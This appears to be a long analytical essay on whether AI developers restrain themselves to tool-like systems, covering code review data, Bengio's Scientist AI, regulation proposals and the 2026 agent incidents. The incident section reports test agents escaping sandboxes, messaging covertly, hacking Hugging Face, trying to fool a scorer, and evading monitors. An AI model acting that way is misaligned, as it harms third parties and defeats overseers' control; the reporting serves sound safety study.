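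Reviewing finished work can also be worth the cost when checking each step isn't. Suppose a change consists of a hundred edits, and checking them one by one would cost $50 in total and save $2.50. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that a bug costing $5,000 has survived the tests, and that a 20-minute review of the finished change would catch it half the time. The review would cost $20 and save $50 on average. Programmers roughly followed this practice of reviewing finished changes before there were agents, and the savings explain why someone might switch off the prompts and still read the pull request.

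The calculation counts only losses that fall on whoever decides whether to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill that gap in incentives. It also assumes that a reviewer's time has a fixed value. Once agents produce more finished changes than people can read, reviewers' time becomes scarcer, and some reviews that used to be worthwhile may no longer be.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

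*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company as this happened. The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of the AI products, so the conditions were about as favourable as they get. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

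| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company reached its target after ten months. Part of the increase was a company-wide trend. To separate it out, He and colleagues compared developers only with others at the company in the same month, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They consider the exact size uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

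The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. The amount of careful reading per person seems to have stayed nearly fixed, and the company relied on software for the rest. Late in the period, it began letting some pull requests through with only an AI review and automatic approval.

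When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to merge after the first one. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the label, so there was little other code left to compare. Even so, the pattern fits a shortage of reviewers better than a decision that AI's code needed less review than people's own.

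Quality didn't visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. Much of the old human review may have caught little, in which case dropping it was sensible. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to. Or the damage may take longer to appear. Reversals don't measure whether code has become hard to understand, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out that kind of harm. The steady merge rate doesn't show that quality held up, because the people and programs deciding what to merge had changed.

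Other projects show a more uneven decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. The large drop was in reviews of pull requests from people who run fleets of agents. Other people reviewed about 50% of these in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI closed without an explicit review.

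### Supervised work inside the laboratories

The companies that build the models have gone further than most of their customers in using agents, and they too report that people are still involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how the company's researchers used coding agents. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully in the previous six months, over half needed at least one human intervention. An AI program decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

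Nearly half of these successes needed no intervention, which would have been remarkable a year or two earlier. But managers still had to expect to step in on some tasks, and couldn't know in advance which ones. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. At that ratio nobody can approve every step, since each person would have to follow about 25 hours of activity per working day. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

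In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

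Claude hadn't reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution with nobody involved. A person who gives Claude an assignment and checks the result would still count as supervising at level 4, so "leads" describes who does the work but doesn't specify how closely anyone checks it. Anthropic based the ratings on its own records, such as internal messages, which are hard for outsiders to verify.

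According to the same announcement, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion. Another system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week. Roughly 50 of those reached a person, out of more than 200 million actions a week. People there now see these exceptions and whatever finished work they choose to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has still become the company's bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

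### What trading firms kept

By 2012 high-frequency traders were letting programs place orders without approval, as Branwen's argument about speed would suggest, but they limited what the programs could do. A firm can set limits on which shares a program may trade, how large an order it may place, how far its price may be from the market price, and how much it can lose before it shuts down. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required brokers to have automatic controls that check orders against some of these limits before they reach an exchange.

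Such controls failed at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, in August 2012. A faulty software installation made its system send out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Nobody seriously proposed that people should go back to approving orders. In terms of the break-even sum, the possible loss (L) was enormous, but the cost of a person's time to check an order (t × w) was still higher than any single order was worth, so the remedy was to limit L.

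Claude Code users can write rules that forbid a command in every mode. In auto mode, Claude can make many edits without asking, but the default rules block it from merging a pull request that no person has approved. Anthropic also advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to live systems.

The comparison between trading programs and coding agents is weakest on how firmly limits can be enforced. A trading program can do little but buy, sell and cancel, so engineers can write its limits as numbers that software enforces exactly. A coding agent can run almost any command, and whether a deletion is routine or disastrous depends on what is in the folder. Auto mode therefore relies mainly on another model's judgment to limit the agent, and that model misjudged 11% of the test commands. A bad change to a program may also go unnoticed for months,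 while a trading loss appears on a screen within seconds.

In programming, the approval claim is right about single steps. Users stopped checking them carefully, many switched the prompts off, and Anthropic changed the default to match. People still have a real say over plans and over which work to do, but they are reviewing finished code less thoroughly as agents produce more of it.

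## Scientist AI and other proposals for systems that do not act

The companies described so far wanted to build agents, so their behavior can't test the restraint claim, that developers who voluntarily limit themselves to tools don't keep to that limit. Even the laboratories that paused some of their agents in 2026 had already built them. The clearest case of a developer who set out to avoid building agents is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In February 2025 he and twelve co-authors proposed a powerful AI that would explain and predict without acting, and in June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

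### Theories and probabilities

Bengio and his co-authors call the system Scientist AI. As they describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, it has two parts. A world model proposes theories about causes and effects that could explain a body of data. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and reports the probability that the answer is true. It should consider every plausible theory, giving more weight to those that fit the data well and are short:

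```
weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

P(answer | question) = sum over all theories of
                       weight × P(answer | question, theory)
```

The weights add up to 1. In an invented example, several people in a drug trial develop liver problems, and a doctor asks how likely a higher dose is to harm the next patient. One theory, with a weight of 0.7, is that a contaminated batch caused the problems, which would put the risk at 1%. Another, with a weight of 0.3, is that the drug caused them, which would put the risk at 40%. The answer is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%, whereas a model that used only the likelier theory would answer 1%.

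Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum over them, partly from examples that the world model generates. More computing power should bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities for the available data, but those probabilities could still mislead if the data were poor.

The training data would also look different from a chatbot's. A language model learns to continue text whether or not the text is true. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio gave the example of a claim that the Earth is flat. His system's data would record only that somebody made the claim. The system would have to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat, and it might find that a shared false belief explains such claims better than a flat Earth does. Developers would label a much smaller set of statements, such as measurements and proved theorems, as facts.

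### Why the designers expect it to have no goals

The 2025 paper argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could affect the world only through the probabilities it reports, and its designers think its training would give it no goals.

Their main reason is that training would never depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. If a company published a model's election forecasts and rewarded the model whenever they came true, the model could earn rewards by swaying voters. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain a fixed collection of data, so influencing an election would gain it nothing.

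A forecast can affect events even without such a reward. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast true, but a reassuring forecast might also have come true. Users could spare the system from choosing between the two by asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. Questions with contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any probability is consistent with an impossible premise. Bengio and his co-authors want the system to reject such questions.

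They also considered whether a theory could fit the data while containing a hidden agenda. Their formula penalizes extra length, so an agenda that takes 10 more bits to write down makes a theory 1,024 times less likely before anyone looks at the data. This argument is good for theories but weaker for the neural network that approximates the probabilities, because nobody writes out what the network has learned.

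Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with the network more directly. They argue that serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, such as rating each step of a dangerous plan as safe. A network with random settings would almost never do this. They then group possible networks by how well they do on the training objective and prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

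```
chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

The result depends on C being small. A network that can translate French is also extremely rare among random ones, yet training finds it because translating well improves its score. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the objective rewards danger, but danger might happen to accompany something useful for prediction. C would also be difficult to measure in a real network, since the dangerous answers would be spread over many questions. Engineers would still need to test whether C is small, because the safety of an actual system would depend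 on it.

### What the system would be for

One of the three uses the 2025 paper proposes is scientific research. Scientist AI would compare theories and suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between them, and people would carry it out. This would preserve much of the advantage that Gwern Branwen saw in learners that pick their own examples. In the earlier glue example, the system could suggest testing 50 degrees first, and a technician could heat the sample.

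Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of the rule, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. In the drug example, a 5% limit would stop the higher dose, but a model that had settled on the contaminated batch as the explanation would let it through.

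The authors also want to use the system to study whether and how anyone can safely build a superintelligent agent. They would not trust an agent with this question, because it might recommend a design that served its own ends. They leave room for agents because they think a safe one might be necessary to defend people against a dangerous one.

The guardrail is the use that depends least on other companies' restraint, and Bengio and his co-authors included it because they expected others to build agents anyway. But the 2025 paper holds that a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested this would roughly double the computing bill, Bengio mostly agreed, though he said a guardrail might need less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. A company whose competitors skip the guardrail would bear that cost alone.

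### LawZero's money and results

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he founded the non-profit to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. LawZero started with 15 employees and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In August 2025 it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for Scientist AI. The Quantum Record's *‘Godfather of AI’ Proposes New Type of Neural Network* puts the total at $35 million after that grant. On the revenue figures given earlier, Anthropic took in $35 million in under five hours during the third quarter of 2026.

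By 2026 LawZero had about 30 employees. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) still described it as a humble non-profit with the feel of a startup. Its main result on Scientist AI is the mathematical argument of July 2026, which sets requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished method. LawZero has also studied existing models, including whether they might be able to detect that they are in training.

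In April 2026, when Wiblin recorded the interview, Bengio agreed that the plan was to train a rough early version soon, though he expected it not to meet all the mathematical conditions. He also wanted to show with small models that the method makes them more honest without making them less capable. Capability is in question because Scientist AI gives up the kind of training that taught o3 to search and run code. Bengio's method may reach similar ability through better explanations, but only a working system could show this.

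Training an agent that could compete with the leading ones would take about as much computing power as they use, which Bengio said his "little nonprofit" could not afford. He hopes that companies, governments or donors will pay for it once the small models work. So far LawZero has shown that people can fund research on a non-agent for a year or two, which is much easier than keeping customers without selling them an agent.

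### Tallinn's loop around a predictor without goals

The 2025 paper acknowledges that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer with ordinary software, and including the result in the next question. Tallinn's hypothetical master function from 2011, which sent packets of data to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, used the same loop with a weaker predictor.

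As one safeguard, the paper's system remembers nothing from one question to the next. This makes it harder for the predictor to develop a long-term plan of its own, but Tallinn's program could keep a record of earlier exchanges and send it with each question. Chatbots have no lasting memory either, and developers easily added one with wrapper programs.

Another safeguard is to leave the AI out of the question, or to ask about a world in which it has no influence. That protects against a predictor with a goal of affecting the world through its answers. Here the predictor has no goal but the loop does, and an accurate answer about oxygen would help the loop achieve it.

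A better answer is the guardrail, in which a second copy of Scientist AI could check each question or answer, predict that sending the packets would probably kill people, and withhold the answer. This would work as long as the guardrail detected the harm and whoever ran the system left it in place. A company could keep the model on its own computers and force every customer through the check, but someone with a copy of the model could remove the guardrail, as Bengio told Wiblin. The paper therefore adds laws, security measures and treaties to its technical safeguards.

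So this answer deals with one of the two ways a goal can get into the system. If the argument is right, the model won't acquire a goal by accident during training. A person can still supply one, and the more accurate the model is, the more capable the resulting agent will be. The July 2026 paper excludes misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor from what it tries to prove.

An agent made this way would still be easier to inspect, because its goal and its rules for choosing actions would be in ordinary code that people could read, and the predictor would have no reason to mislead anyone who asked about the likely consequences. Current agents get much of their behavior from training, so reading the wrapper's code doesn't reveal all of it. Karnofsky asked why the person couldn't be the one to act. Bengio's design would make that question easier to answer case by case, because anyone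 could see what the machine was about to do and why.

### Bengio's plan for an agent

At LawZero's launch, Bengio argued that people don't need agents to benefit from AI, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. By April 2026 he was also designing an agent. He told Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents", and that the next step after the guardrail was an agent with the same safety guarantees. In July, LawZero confirmed in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its researchers were working on such extensions.

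The agent would begin with questions to the predictor. In simplified form:

```
repeat:
    for each candidate action:
        benefit = P(user's goal is reached | action, history)
        risk    = P(harm | action, history)
    discard actions whose risk is above the limit
    carry out the remaining action with the highest benefit
    add the result to history
```

This is Karnofsky's 2011 program with execute() in place of report(), apart from the line that discards risky actions and the feedback at the end. Wiblin pointed out that critics had once attacked the proposal because it would be so easy to convert into an agent. Bengio now presents the conversion as an advantage, provided the safety check is included.

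It is difficult to keep an agent's choice of actions from defeating the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000. If an agent considers 10,000 harmful actions that would help it reach its goal, about ten will get through, and if it searches for the highest benefit, it may well pick one. Bengio proposes using one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and training it to avoid actions where its estimate of harm is unreliable. The system would also output its confidence in each estimate, so software could reject doubtful cases. A company that adds the guardrail to somebody else's agent can't control the agent's training in this way.

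This change of emphasis supports the restraint claim less than it seems to. LawZero was not losing customers to a rival's agent, and the 2025 paper had already suggested that Scientist AI with guardrails might be a good starting point for a general agent, so Bengio did not break a promise. Still, he concluded that a system that only predicts would not be enough for the market, and his account of the competition closely matches the claim. He told Wiblin that a company that refused to release a dangerous model would fall out of the race, and Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he sees the same pressure behind the leading laboratories' preference for agents.

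Bengio hopes to escape that pressure by offering companies an agent that is both safe and competitive. In an interview later in 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he also said he wanted companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI.

### Aguirre's limit on three properties together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund LawZero, wants governments to set the limit. His essay Keep The Future Human defines Tool AI in terms of autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence. He considers a system most dangerous when it is high in all three, and would bar companies from building such a system until they can guarantee that it is secure.

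A ban on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence would allow some systems that Karnofsky would have called agents, such as a self-driving car, which acts without asking anyone but only drives. It would also allow a chatbot that is general and intelligent but leaves its user to act. The work agents of 2026 are close to the forbidden combination, since they handle many kinds of work and their makers are trying to reduce the supervision they need. Which systems the ban covered would depend on how a regulator measured each property. Autonomy is the hardest to determine in advance, because anyone can make a finished model more autonomous by running it in a loop.

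The proposal would require governments to do several things:

- They would track the computing power that companies use for AI and verify the figures.
- They would set a maximum, and enforce it through both law and the hardware itself.
- They would make developers strictly liable for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- They would apply safety standards that become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties.

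Computing power is convenient to regulate because the most capable models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than lines of code. But a cap would slow chatbots as well as agents, since both can use the same model. Liability fits the purpose better because a company could sell advice as before and would take on extra risk only when it let the system act. In the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile, liability raises the cost of errors to the company, including errors that harm outsiders, which gives it a reason to keep a person involved.

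The European Union has taken a first step in this direction. Its AI Act uses the amount of computation used in training to decide which general models carry extra duties, but it doesn't forbid anyone from exceeding the threshold. A hard cap would also need cooperation from the countries that make the chips and those that host the data centres. Otherwise companies could move, and a country that kept to the cap might worry about one that didn't. Aguirre argues that giving up general autonomous systems wouldn't weaken national security, but a government would have to believe that this is true of its rivals too.

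Aguirre's plan would replace voluntary restraint with law. By asking for that law, he concedes much of the claim that companies will not restrain themselves. If they could be relied on to stay with tools, governments would have little need to track their chips.

### AlphaFold and the systems nobody needs to restrain

Some AI systems have stayed tools without any such plan. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, with a confidence score for each part. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI cites AlphaFold as the best-known evidence that AI can advance science without being an agent. Weather services now run AI forecasts too.

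The simplest reason these systems remain tools is that their output is narrow. AlphaFold outputs the coordinates of a protein structure, and running it in a loop produces more coordinates. A weather forecast likewise contains no instructions to carry out. An agent needs something that chooses what to do with the result, and AlphaFold was not designed to make that choice.

Branwen's argument from speed is also weaker when slow experiments follow a prediction. Suppose a biologist takes a day to study the predictions and choose an experiment, and the laboratory work takes 59 days. Removing the biologist would make the cycle less than 2% faster. If robots cut the laboratory work to three days, removing the biologist would make the cycle 33% faster, and the pressure to do so would be much greater.

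In medicine, regulation adds another barrier. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans, and doctors normally make the decision. But regulators don't always require a doctor at every step. In 2018 the agency authorised a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image. It is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it only recommends whether to see a specialist. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 80,000 women, software helped decide whether each scan needed one radiologist or two. People still made the decisions, but the number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers.

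Agents have begun to use specialised systems as components. In 2024 James Zou's group at Stanford and its collaborators described a "Virtual Lab" in which several language-model agents discussed how to design nanobodies, small proteins that can bind to a virus. The agents chose a version of AlphaFold as one of three programs to use and wrote code to work with them. People set the aim, then made and tested 92 designs in a laboratory. AlphaFold remained a tool, but an agent, rather than a biologist, made part of the decision about when to use it.

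This arrangement closely matches Eric Drexler's picture of many specialised services, although he expected people to make more of the choices. It also means that limiting each component does little to limit the whole. AlphaFold's makers gave up nothing by leaving it a tool, so its success is little evidence of whether restraint would last when it required giving something up. LawZero, by contrast, set out to avoid agents while others built them, but it was designing one within a year, before it had a product to sell. This is only modest support for the claim that restraint does not last, because Bengio had left room for building agents from the start.

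## The agent incidents and pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Bengio, had agents to give up and customers who would miss them. That summer, agents the companies were testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. Each company then voluntarily stopped some of its work while competitors remained free to continue. But the restraint claim is about limiting AI to tools, so it matters whether the companies gave up agents or only postponed the next ones.

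### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. Each agent had to break into a given program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that OpenAI intended to have no open connection to the internet or to other agents.

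According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. No one had told them to do either. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Altman later told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model.

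Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI blamed its own setup as well as the models. The agents ran without the instructions, automatic reviewers and monitors that came with the versions customers use. In a test after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual wrapper and instructions cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. The company also calculated that if its current monitors had been running, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed unapproved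 messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant those findings were.

OpenAI made these findings about itself, and the outside researchers did not check them. If the findings are right, they give the company a reason to supervise its agents more closely and keep selling them. Finding that the cause was the agents' ability to act would have been much worse for the business.

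### What the agents were trying to find out

Many of the hacking tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read a published paper about the test, which led them to expect that a scorer would also review the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained the wrong way.

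OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each had written down.

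| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Passwords or infrastructure that the group could share | 66 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. The main reason was the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the AI systems they used for much of the analysis are often unreliable.

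Most of this behavior looks like an attempt to complete the assigned task by unacceptable means. A model rewarded by a program that grades its work can learn to satisfy the program instead of doing the job, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test system became more common during the training of a model that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced them.

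The help agents gave one another is harder to explain this way. Some took risks with their own tasks so that others could learn something, which an agent aiming only at its own score would not have done. In one kind of experiment, an agent shut down the program it was supposed to hack, to see whether an easier copy would replace it. If that failed, the agent had almost no chance of completing its task. Others set up a script to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers, when the information could no longer help them.

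Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, in her personal view, the attack was far worse than earlier incidents. Compared with the cheating known six months before, it felt to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company, and she worries that they could corrupt the systems meant to find them. A reader of her essay suggested a simpler description, in which a system tries very hard to complete its task and finds communication and concealment useful.

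The evidence is closer to the reader's description. The agents that sacrificed their own runs often reasoned that their chances were already close to zero, so they gave up little. Their willingness to stop is also the opposite of the self-preservation in the usual takeover argument. But agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to others, so the project outlasted any one agent. It did not outlast the task, because all of them were trying to beat the same test. Some agents also refused to join, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical."

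The incident shows that training on results can produce agents that treat nearly any means as acceptable and that cooperate without being told to. It doesn't show agents with goals that outlast the task, which is the kind of agency that worries people most. Nobody tested what these agents would have done with a different aim, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

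### Three pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August, and by the end of November the two companies had announced or reportedly decided on four more limits.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Customer products, smaller training runs |
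| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Sales of Claude |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Customer products |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales of Claude, smaller research projects |

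*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the then-unreleased Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own rules call "Critical". OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its sandboxes and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run would stay on hold until it had more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

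Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued throughout the pause. Altman told his followers that OpenAI still expected to "ship great new models soon" and that the pause would affect only later ones. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began selling Astra a few days later. OpenAI wrote in the September account of its research described earlier that the pause "did not halt all research".

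Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a good sign. She argued that a laboratory should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard and need not set the length of the delay in advance, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By that measure, a short pause can be genuine. However, OpenAI both set the standard and decided when it had met it, and Axios expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts would last.

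Anthropic's pause became public at the end of August. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its agents, too, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during testing. Anthropic's post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says that the company also stopped hacking tests run with outside organisations. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

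### Eleven days without tools

The next incident came in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September, which fits OpenAI's statement that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. This time the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and also stopped "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", where inference means running a trained model.

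This is the closest either company came to Karnofsky's proposal. For 11 days OpenAI kept its best models but took away their means of acting, roughly the reverse of Auto-GPT, which had given GPT-4 the means to act. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as having resumed "internal inference", so the ban apparently covered its own staff but not customers' agents.

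During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape from their sandboxes. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker assurance than saying there was no route. It then restored the models' tools, but no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training.

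OpenAI announced all this on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had reported further weaknesses the day before. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

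Meanwhile, OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in tests. This was a bigger sacrifice than delaying research, because OpenAI was about to put the model on sale. But GPT-6 Astra remained available, and GPT-6.2 arrived in ChatGPT Work in November, so customers always had access to an agent.

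### Anthropic's delay in November

No incident prompted the latest limit. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to work on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

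Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei described this as a first step towards slowing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The wait restricts one internal use of an agent, whereas the earlier pauses had mostly restricted training. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so two weeks without the newest model is a real setback.

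### Who wanted to slow down

Amodei first argued publicly for a slower pace on 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic adopted the first measure unilaterally, as Mills (2026) reports in *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach*. The other two depend on rivals and governments.

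Some of the pressure came from inside the companies. An employee petition called for pacing AI development, and Altman told reporters in Congress that it was "very important", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. He also said he "wouldn't use the word deceleration". By September he was talking to his staff about a voluntary pause that OpenAI might coordinate with its rivals. Platformer described a wider debate over whether the METR report should prompt lawmakers to create ways to control the pace of development.

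On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a government-arranged accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. President Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and had said a few days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A company that broke the accord would therefore face little risk of government punishment.

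Commercial pressure pushed the other way and had already changed one promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its own rules for developing dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The restraint claim predicts this kind of change, although Anthropic had promised to pause development and had never promised to sell only tools.

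The pauses took place while demand for agents was growing. Anthropic's revenue was still rising fast, and its stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, more than any other listing in history. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Altman discussed slowing down that same week.

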